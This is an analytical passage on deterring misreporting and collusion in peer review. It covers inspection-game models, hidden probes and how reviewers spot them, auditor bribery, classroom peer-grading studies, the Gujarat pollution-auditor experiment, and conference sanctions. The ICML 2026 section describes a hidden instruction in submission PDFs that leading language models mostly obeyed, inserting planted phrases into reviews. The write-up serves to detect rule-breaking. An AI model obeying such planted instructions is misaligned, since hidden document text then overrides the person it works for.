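Their model starts from the puzzle of why two reviewers, Ann and Ben, would agree to inflate each other's scores. Once Ann is reviewing Ben's paper, inflating its score takes effort and risks a sanction, while the score of her own paper depends only on what Ben does. She does better to let Ben inflate her score and review his paper honestly. Ben can work this out, so if they will never deal with each other again, no deal should form, however badly they both want their papers accepted.

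Repetition solves the colluders' problem. Authors see the reviews of their own papers, so Ben will find out if Ann lets him down. There is another deadline in a few months, and the group where they met remembers who kept their word. Let b be the value of one inflated review to the paper's author, δ the weight that colluders give to the next round, e the effort of writing a convincing inflated review, a the cost of using up a bid, ρ the chance that the bid secures the paper, and S the sanction. The deal lasts only if the detection probability is no higher than

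(δb − e − a/ρ)/S

This is the deterrence condition with future favours as the gain. With Xing and Brian's default values, the threshold is 0.113.

The detection probability here is the chance that a reviewer is caught and punished for a single inflated review. If audits penalise 80 percent of false reports, reaching the threshold of 0.113 requires an audit rate of about 0.14. But the default sanction is as large as the gain from five inflated reviews, which is more than many organisers can impose. If the sanction only matched the gain from one, the threshold would rise to 0.565 and the required audit rate to about 0.71.

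Below the threshold, better detection does little to deter collusion. Raising the probability of detection from 0.03 to 0.06 makes the deal less profitable but still worth keeping. In a simulation with 20,000 reviewers, collusion broke down at a lower probability, 0.079, because colluders competed for the same papers and larger groups were easier to detect. No conference publishes its bids, so Xing and Brian had to assume several of the payoffs. The existence of a threshold seems more believable than its exact value.

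The threshold also rises as inflated reviews become easier to write. If bids succeed two thirds of the time and the effort of writing a review is worth 0.4b, Xing and Brian's figure for a review written by hand, the threshold is 0.084. If a language model cuts that effort to 0.08b, the threshold rises to 0.148.

Collusion hardly shows up in averages. In a simulated conference with 6,000 submissions, 5 percent of reviewers colluded using the best disguises. They pushed out 70 honest papers, but the average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations, because the replacements were nearly as good. The most successful of four detectors found 26 percent of these colluders, and about four in five of the people it flagged were innocent. Like other statistical tests for suspicious patterns, such a detector is useful only for choosing whom to audit. Auditors should then check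 whether a reviewer's generous errors favour authors who have been generous to that reviewer, including in earlier rounds.

Random assignment directly weakens a deal between colluding reviewers. In the simulation, capping the probability of each pairing cut the success rate of the best-disguised bids from 67.3 to 31.1 percent, while honest reviewers kept 96.8 percent of their match quality. Forbidding two people from reviewing each other's papers barely affected these bids, because the colluders had organised in rings.

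The cap also makes it harder for partners to police each other. Bids are private, so if Ann never gets Ben's paper, he can't tell whether she was unlucky or didn't bid. He has to decide how many misses in a row will end the deal. At a success rate of 67.3 percent, a limit of three to five misses keeps Ann bidding and gives a loyal partner less than a 10 percent chance of an undeserved break-up. At 31.1 percent, he would need a limit of seven to keep that chance below 10 percent, but Ann would stop bidding if the limit were above five. Xing and Brian therefore advise conferences to publish the cap, so that colluders know a miss is weak evidence of cheating. The cap's effect on policing is fragile, however, because a pair willing to accept a 16 percent chance of an undeserved break-up could still use a limit of five.

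### Reviewers who know what the organiser will check

A reviewer who recognises every audited item can read those carefully and lie or guess on the rest. She passes every check, so a larger penalty would not deter her.

A reviewer who recognises only some of the probes can often still gain by lying about the other items. Suppose 28.6 percent of her items are probes, just enough to deter a lie worth 10, and she recognises half of them. Probes make up only 16.7 percent of the remaining items, so she gains by lying about those items. The organiser would have to raise the share of probes to 44 percent to deter her again. The problem is worse in TRUPEQA, the scheme by Chakraborty and colleagues that gives more weight to students who grade probes accurately. A student who recognises her probes and grades them carefully gains extra influence for the grades she makes up.

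Reviewers can work together to identify probes. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns against hiding a few probes in a large batch for this reason, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that probes are vulnerable to collusion.

Others find clues that have nothing to do with the work. Naderi and Cutler (2025), in *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, retested 26 online workers whose earlier ratings of video quality had looked suspicious. Fifteen passed the usual probes but failed once the researchers changed a technical property of the files that was invisible to viewers. Lightly compressed videos, which should have looked the same as the originals, averaged −1.9 on a scale from −3 to 3 when the researchers screened workers with the old probes, and −0.1 when they used the new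 ones.

Naderi and Cutler put two sets of new probes in each session, using one to reject bad submissions and the other only to measure the accuracy of the remaining ones. They rejected 38.8 percent of submissions. Participants whose submissions were accepted passed the second set 97.5 percent of the time.

Keeping probes secret takes a lot of work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a laboratory in Houston slipped invented cases into its analysts' normal work. Leaving aside the second checks that examiners knew about (40 in all), analysts recognised 51 of 861 completed cases, or 6 percent. The clues included handwriting too neat for a police officer's and a gun from the laboratory's own collection. Another examiner said that a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it, and correctly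 identified it as a test. Analysts get a gift card for spotting a test case and pay a dollar for a wrong guess, so the laboratory learns about its mistakes. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like this needs at least two full-time staff.

An organiser can compare open checks with secret ones to find out whether people behave better when they know about a check. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* made this comparison in a hospital. In 3,047 matched pairs of observations, staff cleaned their hands 78 percent of the time when they knew someone was watching and 55 percent when they didn't. Most of the open observers were nurses and most of the secret ones were medical students, so differences between the observers may explain part of the gap. Staff can also notice secret observers, as they did in several studies cited in *Strategies to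 prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene*.

An instructor could tell students which 200 reports will be checked, then secretly check another 200 chosen at random. If 10 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second contradict the reference, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The surest remedy is to choose the audited items after all the reports are in, so that students can't recognise them when reporting. This means giving up reusable probes and obtaining a new reference each time.

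### Audits the organiser would rather skip

When deterrence works, audits find only honest errors. An organiser who is free to skip them will be tempted to, and reviewers who expect this will start lying again. Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game.

Suppose an audit costs 40, and auditing a false report is worth 200 to the organiser because it corrects the result. The organiser has made no binding promise. If a share q of reports are false, the average audit is worth 200q, so auditing pays only if q is above 20 percent. If fewer reviewers lie, the organiser stops auditing, and then everyone has a reason to lie. If more of them lie, the organiser audits everything, and then nobody does. As Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013) explain in *Inspection and crime prevention*, neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so both randomise. In equilibrium, reviewers lie exactly 20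 percent of the time, and the organiser audits just often enough to make lying and honesty equally attractive:

| Penalty | Audit rate | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28.6% | 20% |
| 100 | 14.3% | 20% |
| 500 | 2.9% | 20% |

A larger penalty lowers the audit rate but not the amount of lying, a result that Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit to Tsebelis. The organiser's own costs and benefits determine how much reviewers lie. But in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' own version, the inspector keeps the fine, so a larger fine makes inspection more worthwhile and reduces violations. An organiser who keeps forfeited bonuses has a similar incentive to audit, but also profits from wrongly imposed penalties.

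According to *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), laboratory experiments have found that higher punishments reduce inspection, as the theory predicts, but that offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

With a penalty of 50, the organiser does the same number of audits whether or not it has made a binding promise to audit, and these cost 11.4 per report. If it has made the promise, nobody has a reason to lie. Otherwise, it also loses 28.6 per report to unaudited lies, which brings the total to 40, the same as auditing every report.

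A promise to audit deters misreporting only if reviewers believe it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) points out that when people can't observe the audit rate, they respond to what they think it is. If an organiser audits 30 percent of reports but reviewers expect 15 percent, they behave as if the rate were 15 percent. The warning signs are a growing gap between planned and completed audits, and mismatches that become more common after a period with few audits. Publishing the number of completed audits after each round would help with both.

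The organiser can make the promise binding with a public random draw. Once the reports are in, the organiser publishes a numbered list of them, then uses the next national lottery result to select which ones to audit, under a rule announced beforehand, so anyone can check the selection. The draw costs almost nothing, but it doesn't ensure that the audits are done, so the organiser should also publish how many it completed.

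Another is to pay for the audits in advance. *Combatting Fraud in Artificial Currency Based Government Benefits Programs* (2024) observes that an administrator who pays for each audit has a reason to do fewer than the budget allows. In models where audits are free, the administrator always uses the whole budget. An instructor who has already hired a marker for 50 hours saves nothing by skipping an audit. The drawback is that the money is spent even if fewer audits would have been enough.

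A fixed audit budget also has to last the whole course, because once students can see that the audits have run out, the threat of an audit no longer deters misreporting. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector who can commit to a random schedule keeps the other side honest for as long as inspections remain.

The organiser can also delegate auditing to someone who is paid to do it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* notes that a separately rewarded supervisor can restore commitment but creates an opportunity for collusion.

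### Auditors who shirk or take bribes

An auditor paid for each audit has a reason to finish it but not to do it well. Even if all the reviewers are honest, careful references might contradict 10 percent of their reports. An auditor who approves every report without reading it would then reach the same verdict as a careful auditor 90 percent of the time. Paying for each mismatch is worse, because it rewards auditors for inventing mismatches.

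The organiser can plant reports it knows to be false. Suppose a careful audit takes effort worth 40 and catches 80 percent of planted reports. If one audit in ten contains a planted report, the auditor has to lose at least 500 for each miss for careful work to be worth the effort. If one in four does, a loss of 200 is enough, but the auditor then spends a quarter of the time on reports that need no checking. Planted reports also have to look real, as the Houston laboratory found with its test cases.

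Larger penalties let the organiser audit less often, but they also increase the bribe a reviewer is willing to pay. A reviewer who faces a penalty of 50 will pay an auditor up to 50 to avoid it. If a second auditor repeats one audit in ten and always exposes a corrupt verdict, the first auditor must stand to lose at least 500 to be deterred from taking that bribe. If the organiser follows Becker's advice and sets the penalty at 1,429, the auditor must stand to lose at least 14,290.

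Hiding names from both sides is an easier protection, since a reviewer can't bribe an auditor she can't identify. Assigning audits at random also makes corrupt or lazy auditors easier to spot, because all auditors should then find mismatches at similar rates. If the usual rate is 10 percent, an honest auditor would find one mismatch or none in 100 audits only about three times in 10,000. As a further safeguard, the Houston laboratory's staff who prepare test cases don't work in the sections they test and report directly to senior management.

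### Honest reviewers who leave or play safe

At the 28.6 percent audit rate, a student who honestly reviews five essays a week for ten weeks has a 77 percent chance of receiving at least one false penalty. Many students will conclude that the system is unfair, and volunteers will stop reviewing. *Audit Games* (2013) models a related harm, a fearful environment that grows with the size of the punishment, and *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) adds the expense of keeping spare staff in case of suspensions. An organiser can measure withdrawal by comparing how many people leave after a false penalty with how many leave after passing an audit.

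The organiser should check the reference before penalising anyone. At the Houston laboratory, every unexpected result came from a badly prepared test. In one test, staff had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. When pairs of firearms examiners worked independently, they disagreed at first in eight of 40 cases and settled all eight by discussion.

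Confirming each mismatch with a second, independent reference would cut the student's chance of a false penalty over the course from 77 to 15 percent. The organiser would have to audit 31.7 percent of reports and get about 22 percent more references in total.

The organiser could instead wait for repeated mismatches before imposing a penalty. Suppose a student loses her bonus only if at least three of ten audited reports are wrong. An honest student has a 7 percent chance of losing it, and one who lies every time is almost certain to lose it. But a single lie raises the risk only to 19 percent, so deterring it would take a penalty nearly six times as large as when each mismatch counts separately. The rule therefore works well against habitual carelessness but does little to stop a student from marking down one rival.

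Appeals can protect honest reviewers with fewer extra references, if liars don't appeal. Suppose the penalty is 50 and an appeal brings a new reference that supports 90 percent of honest reviewers and 20 percent of liars. If reviewers must pay a deposit of 15 and get it back only if they win, a liar loses 2 on average by appealing and an honest reviewer gains 43.5. Since only honest reviewers appeal, the required audit rate falls to 25.4 percent. This assumes the original reference was at fault. A reviewer who made an honest mistake will usually lose the appeal and the deposit, and some reviewers who would win won't dare to appeal.

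Reviewers who stay may protect themselves by avoiding extreme grades. A student who loses a bonus whenever her grade is more than ten points from the instructor's is safer giving an unusual essay a grade near the class average. If reviewers are doing this, the spread of reported grades shrinks over time while the spread of reference grades doesn't.

Firearms examiners at Houston's laboratory can safely answer "inconclusive", because the laboratory doesn't count that as an error. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report that the examiners made no false matches or false exclusions in 51 secret test cases, but answered "inconclusive" in about two fifths of comparisons. Some of the evidence was deliberately poor, and nothing in the study suggests that the examiners were cautious because they feared penalties. Still, a check that always accepts "inconclusive"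 can't distinguish a careful examiner from one who avoids hard decisions.

Fixed pass marks add to the problem. Ipeirotis (2011) argues that they give good workers no reason to do more than pass, and exclude decent workers whose answers are still useful. He proposes paying workers according to the quality of their work instead. For peer evaluation, the organiser could combine graded pay with the correction for chance agreement, under which giving every essay the same middling grade earns nothing. Graded pay needs several audits per reviewer to be reliable, so it suits a long course better than a conference where each person reviews three papers.

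## What happened when audits were tried

Few organisers have published figures on how audits changed their peer evaluations, and most that did so had no control group. One of the fuller records comes from CrowdGrader, a peer-grading tool that de Alfaro and colleagues developed for university courses.

### Top marks for everyone

In one American class, 83 students used CrowdGrader for 27 homework assignments. Each student graded five submissions per assignment, and part of their own mark depended on how closely they agreed with the other graders. The first assignments were fairly easy, so much of the work deserved full marks. Later, submissions with obvious flaws got high marks too. Students who graded carefully lost points for disagreeing with everyone else, which gave them a reason to give high marks too. By the thirteenth assignment, 60 percent of the class was giving full marks to everything.

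The instructor then announced a new procedure that would penalise this, and the share dropped sharply for the next assignment. But the instructor had introduced the procedure in a hurry, and it didn't work. Students soon went back to inflating grades and spending little time on reviews, apparently because they found out that the penalty was ineffective.

De Alfaro and colleagues later let instructors and teaching assistants grade some of the submissions, and scored students against those grades where they existed. They compared assignments from the first half of 2015, in classes of at least 50 students. Across 93 assignments before the change, 24.3 percent of students gave full marks to everything they graded. Across 31 assignments where staff graded some submissions, 11.3 percent did.

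This is a before-and-after comparison, and the second group contains only assignments where the staff chose to grade. Those instructors may have been stricter in other ways or set harder homework. If so, fewer students would honestly have given five top marks in a row.

De Alfaro and colleagues seem to overstate their result when they conclude that collusion on unjustified top grades effectively ceased. When instructors checked top grades, their own grade was within 5 percent of the maximum in 62.7 percent of cases and within 10 percent in 73.3 percent. More than a quarter of the checked top grades were over 10 percent too high, although some may have been honest mistakes.

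The tool's developers had also tried to prevent inflation without audits. An earlier version, CrowdRanker, made students rank submissions, so nobody could put them all first. The rankings were precise, but students intensely disliked having to choose between submissions that seemed equally good. The developers eventually went back to grades, which brought back the problem of inflation.

### A classroom test of hidden probes

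Chakraborty and colleagues compared TRUPEQA, which uses hidden probes to correct each student's bias and reward precision, with a simpler rule common in online courses. The simpler rule grades each paper by the median of its reports and doesn't reward graders for accuracy. The participants were first-year students in a computing course, 27 in one session with the median rule and 42 in another with TRUPEQA.

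Each session had three rounds. In each round, students graded part of a quiz for five anonymous classmates and then saw the grades others had given them. The researchers paid students according to their final rank, from 650 units of an undisclosed currency for the top quarter down to 50 for the bottom quarter, so students could earn more by marking classmates down.

In the first two rounds, students' grades were on average within 2 percent of the researchers' own. In the third, students marked their classmates down by 16 to 17 percent of the available points under the median rule and by 13 to 15 percent under TRUPEQA. So TRUPEQA did little to stop students from marking each other down, but it largely removed the effect on final grades:

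| Third round, before appeals | Median rule | TRUPEQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final grades | 4 of 27 | 1 of 42 |
| Average error, in points (positive means too low) | 0.148 | −0.012 |
| Average squared error | 0.148 | 0.006 |
| Requests for a regrade | 4 of 27 | 3 of 42 |

The improvement probably came from subtracting each student's bias rather than from more careful grading. Grades varied less under TRUPEQA in the first two rounds but more in the third, which Chakraborty and colleagues used for the comparison because it had the most bias.

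The large difference in squared error depends on only five wrong grades, 4 of 27 under one method and 1 of 42 under the other. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues call the difference in regrade requests significant, but the same test gives 42 percent for those counts. Each method also had only one session, so a difference between the two groups of students could also explain the result.

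The experiment also casts some doubt on appeals as a deterrent. Students could appeal their grades on some questions but not on others, and graders marked both kinds down about equally. The graders may not have realised, though, that students could not appeal some of the grades.

### Supervision first, audits later

Mechanical TA, a system from the University of British Columbia, requires students to show that they can grade before it relies on the grades they give. Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown (2015) used it for weekly essays in a class of about 70. They say they could not have assigned essays weekly if teaching assistants had had to grade every one. By 2015, they had three years of experience with the system.

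The preprint on its successor, *Mechanical TA 2*, explains how the parts fit together:

1. Every student starts in a supervised group. A teaching assistant grades all of the group's submissions and reviews, and only the assistant's grades count.
2. Students practise on calibration essays, which staff have already graded. A review starts with ten points and loses the square of the error on each question in the rubric. Being one point off on two questions therefore scores 8, and being two points off on one question scores 6.
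3. A student who earns at least 35 points out of 50 over five recent reviews moves to an independent group, where the median of the classmates' grades counts.
4. Assistants audit a sample of the independent group's work. They also regrade work after a convincing appeal and evaluate everyone who reviewed it. Students who do badly can return to the supervised group.

The developers found that appeals alone missed some bad reviews. A single unfair grade often doesn't change the median, so the student who received it has little reason to appeal. The developers added a way to flag a rude or careless review even when it had not changed the grade, and noticed that students became considerably more satisfied.

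One course that used the new system had 117 students and 11 assignments. Calibration had moved about 40 percent of the students into the independent group by the first assignment and about 80 percent by the second, and the share stayed near that level. Teaching assistants wrote 460 reviews for 1,203 submissions, and students made 75 appeals. If the percentages are roughly right, about 280 of the reviews went to supervised students. That leaves about 180 for audits and appeals among independent students, or about one review for every five of their roughly 920 submissions.

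The 80 percent is also the closest thing to a measure of grading accuracy in that course. By default, a student needs an average score of 7, which they can reach even if they are off by one point on three questions in every review, though this course was slightly stricter. Most students could evidently grade to that standard when staff checked them, but the figure doesn't measure how well they graded unchecked work or would have graded without audits.

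Some of the benefit may have come from teaching rather than deterrence. In a survey, students rated assistants' feedback and calibration about equally useful for learning to review. A 2024 account of *Mechanical TA 2* draws on four offerings of a large undergraduate class and adds a statistical model that estimates how well each student grades and helps direct the audits.

Students did not necessarily trust the grading, even when it was good. Dawson (2015) found that staff were satisfied with the original system, but many students who used it still doubted their classmates' ability to review.

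### Checking the auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on this kind of checking comes from outside peer evaluation. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants have to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so the auditor had an obvious reason to please the plant. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably took no measurements.

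Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test an alternative over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under a new system with four parts:

- A lottery assigned an auditor to each plant.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
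- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well they matched the repeated readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report that a plant was just within the legal limit. The table shows the share of airborne-particle readings that fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

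| | Auditors' reports | Repeated readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change.

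About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The 0.21 estimate also partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

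Duflo and colleagues introduced the new system as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each part contributed. In terms of the deterrence condition, the lottery and the central fund reduced the gain from misreporting, while the repeated readings and the accuracy pay increased what auditors stood to lose by it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeated readings.

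Two results hint at the separate effects. Auditors under the new system reported higher pollution even in the first year, when inaccuracy carried no stated penalty, though they may have worried about losing future work. When accuracy pay began, their reported readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, after allowing for existing trends. But accuracy pay started for all of them at once, so another change at the same time could be responsible for the further rise.

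I expect the same audit rate to produce weaker results in peer evaluation, because a second measurement of a chimney is a much better check on the first than a second opinion on an essay is.

### Conferences that reject the reviewer's own papers

Large machine learning conferences have begun to punish bad reviewers by penalising their own submissions. The usual penalty is desk rejection, in which the organisers reject a paper without regard to its merit. CVPR, a computer vision conference, adopted a rule for 2025 that let program chairs reject a reviewer's papers if an area chair flagged that reviewer as "highly irresponsible". An area chair oversees the reviews of a group of papers.

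CVPR 2025 rejected 19 papers by reviewers who had abandoned their reviews or submitted extremely poor ones, some of them written by language models, according to an announcement quoted in CSPaper's *CVPR 2025 implements strict rules against irresponsible reviewers*. Zhong (2026), in *Position*, notes that the conference would otherwise have accepted all 19 papers. The CVPR guidelines for 2026 keep the sanction and also apply it to late reviews.

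NeurIPS adopted a similar policy in 2025. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes 11 cases in which the chairs reversed a decision because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. The conference had 20,518 reviewers and 21,575 submissions that year. As a milder penalty, the policy also lets the chairs withhold reviews from authors who are late delivering their own.

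ICML penalised far more people in 2026, for a narrower offence. The conference had two sets of rules, which Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. One banned reviewers from using language models at all, and the other allowed them for tasks such as understanding a paper or polishing a review. Nobody who strongly preferred the second set had to work under the ban.

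To catch violations, the organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission. The instruction, invisible to human readers, told language models to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time.

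| Result at ICML 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviews that broke the ban | 795, about 1% of all reviews |
| Reviewers who wrote them | 506 |
| Reviewers removed because more than half of their reviews broke the ban | 51 |
| Reviewers whose submissions the conference rejected | 398 |
| Papers rejected | 497, about 2% of submissions |

The other 108 reviewers had no active submission that depended on their reviewing, so they lost their reviews but no papers. Agarwal and colleagues first linked all 506 reviewers to the rejected papers, then corrected this eight days later.

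The marks probably missed many violations. A reviewer could remove the hidden text or rewrite the model's answer, and the method was public for almost the entire review period. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless cases, such as copying a model's answer straight into the review. Dudík's survey also suggests that reviewers commonly broke the ban.

False accusations seem to have been very rare. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and was only mentioning it. Some reviewers wrote to the chairs to accept responsibility, and the chairs did not mention withdrawing any flags in their statement.

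A public dispute at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, was about the rules rather than the evidence. Its 2025 policy said that highly irresponsible reviewers would "not be able to commit their work" to the conference. The organisers defended desk-rejecting papers on that basis but acknowledged that clearer wording could have avoided confusion.

### Policing conduct and auditing accuracy

These sanctions differ from the audits in earlier sections because they punish what reviewers did, not how far their judgements were from a reference. The 2025 guidelines of ICCV, another computer vision conference, classify one-sentence reviews and reviews that ignore large parts of a paper as highly irresponsible, but not reviews that misunderstand something, miss small details or disagree with other reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues likewise say that they did not judge the quality of the reviews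 they removed.

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* lists low-quality reviews among the offences that can get all of an author's submissions rejected. But all 497 rejections were for forbidden AI use.

Organisers have reason to prefer policing conduct, because auditing reviews against second opinions could punish many honest reviewers. The 795 reviews were about 1 percent of the total, so ICML received roughly 80,000. Suppose it had audited a tenth of them against second opinions and rejected the papers of every reviewer who failed. If second opinions contradicted only 10 percent of honest reviews, the conference would have imposed about 800 false penalties, more than the number of papers it actually rejected. The true rate would probably be higher than 10 percent, since even whole committees at NeurIPS often disagreed.

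A reviewer can obey every rule and still mark down a rival, as long as she writes a plausible review on time and in her own words. Desk rejection also hurts co-authors who did nothing wrong.

None of these figures show whether the sanctions improved reviewing. ICML's *LLM Policy* describes a randomised comparison of its two sets of rules, which could show how allowing AI assistance affects reviews and decisions. The comparison won't measure the effect of the sanctions, because reviewers under both sets of rules faced them.

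### Credits as a smaller penalty

Zhong argues that desk rejection is too harsh for most bad reviewing, so organisers can use it only in extreme cases with clear evidence. The alternative is a system of credits, called OpenReview Points after the website that many of these conferences use to manage reviews. Reviewers would earn points at one conference and could spend them at another. Zhong suggests these values:

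| Ways to earn points | Points | Ways to spend points | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a standard review | 1 | Opt out of an assigned review duty | 5 |
| Complete an emergency review | 2 | Exempt a co-author from reviewing | 10 |
| Be named an outstanding reviewer | 3 extra | Get another expert reviewer for a disputed paper | 50 |
| Take on that expert review | 50 | Register for a conference free | 100 |

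Organisers could also deduct points for minor offences. This would make auditing accuracy more practical, because losing five points to a mistaken second opinion is much easier to accept than losing a paper. It would also loosen the limited-liability constraint, since a reviewer with a positive balance has something to lose besides the reward for the current review.

So far this is only a proposal. It gives one point for a standard review whether or not the reviewer read the paper carefully, so without audits the easiest way to collect points is to write many quick reviews. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rejoinder* that schemes for recognising reviewers can encourage them to pursue speed or public reputation at the expense of quality.

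Someone also has to decide who deserves the extra points. Zhong would reward authors for giving reviewers detailed feedback, which could help reviewers improve. But if that feedback also determined how many points a reviewer received, reviewers would have a reason to please authors. NeurIPS's chairs saw something similar in 2025, when some reviewers raised their scores just to end a discussion with the authors, then stayed silent or remained critical in private discussions with the area chair.
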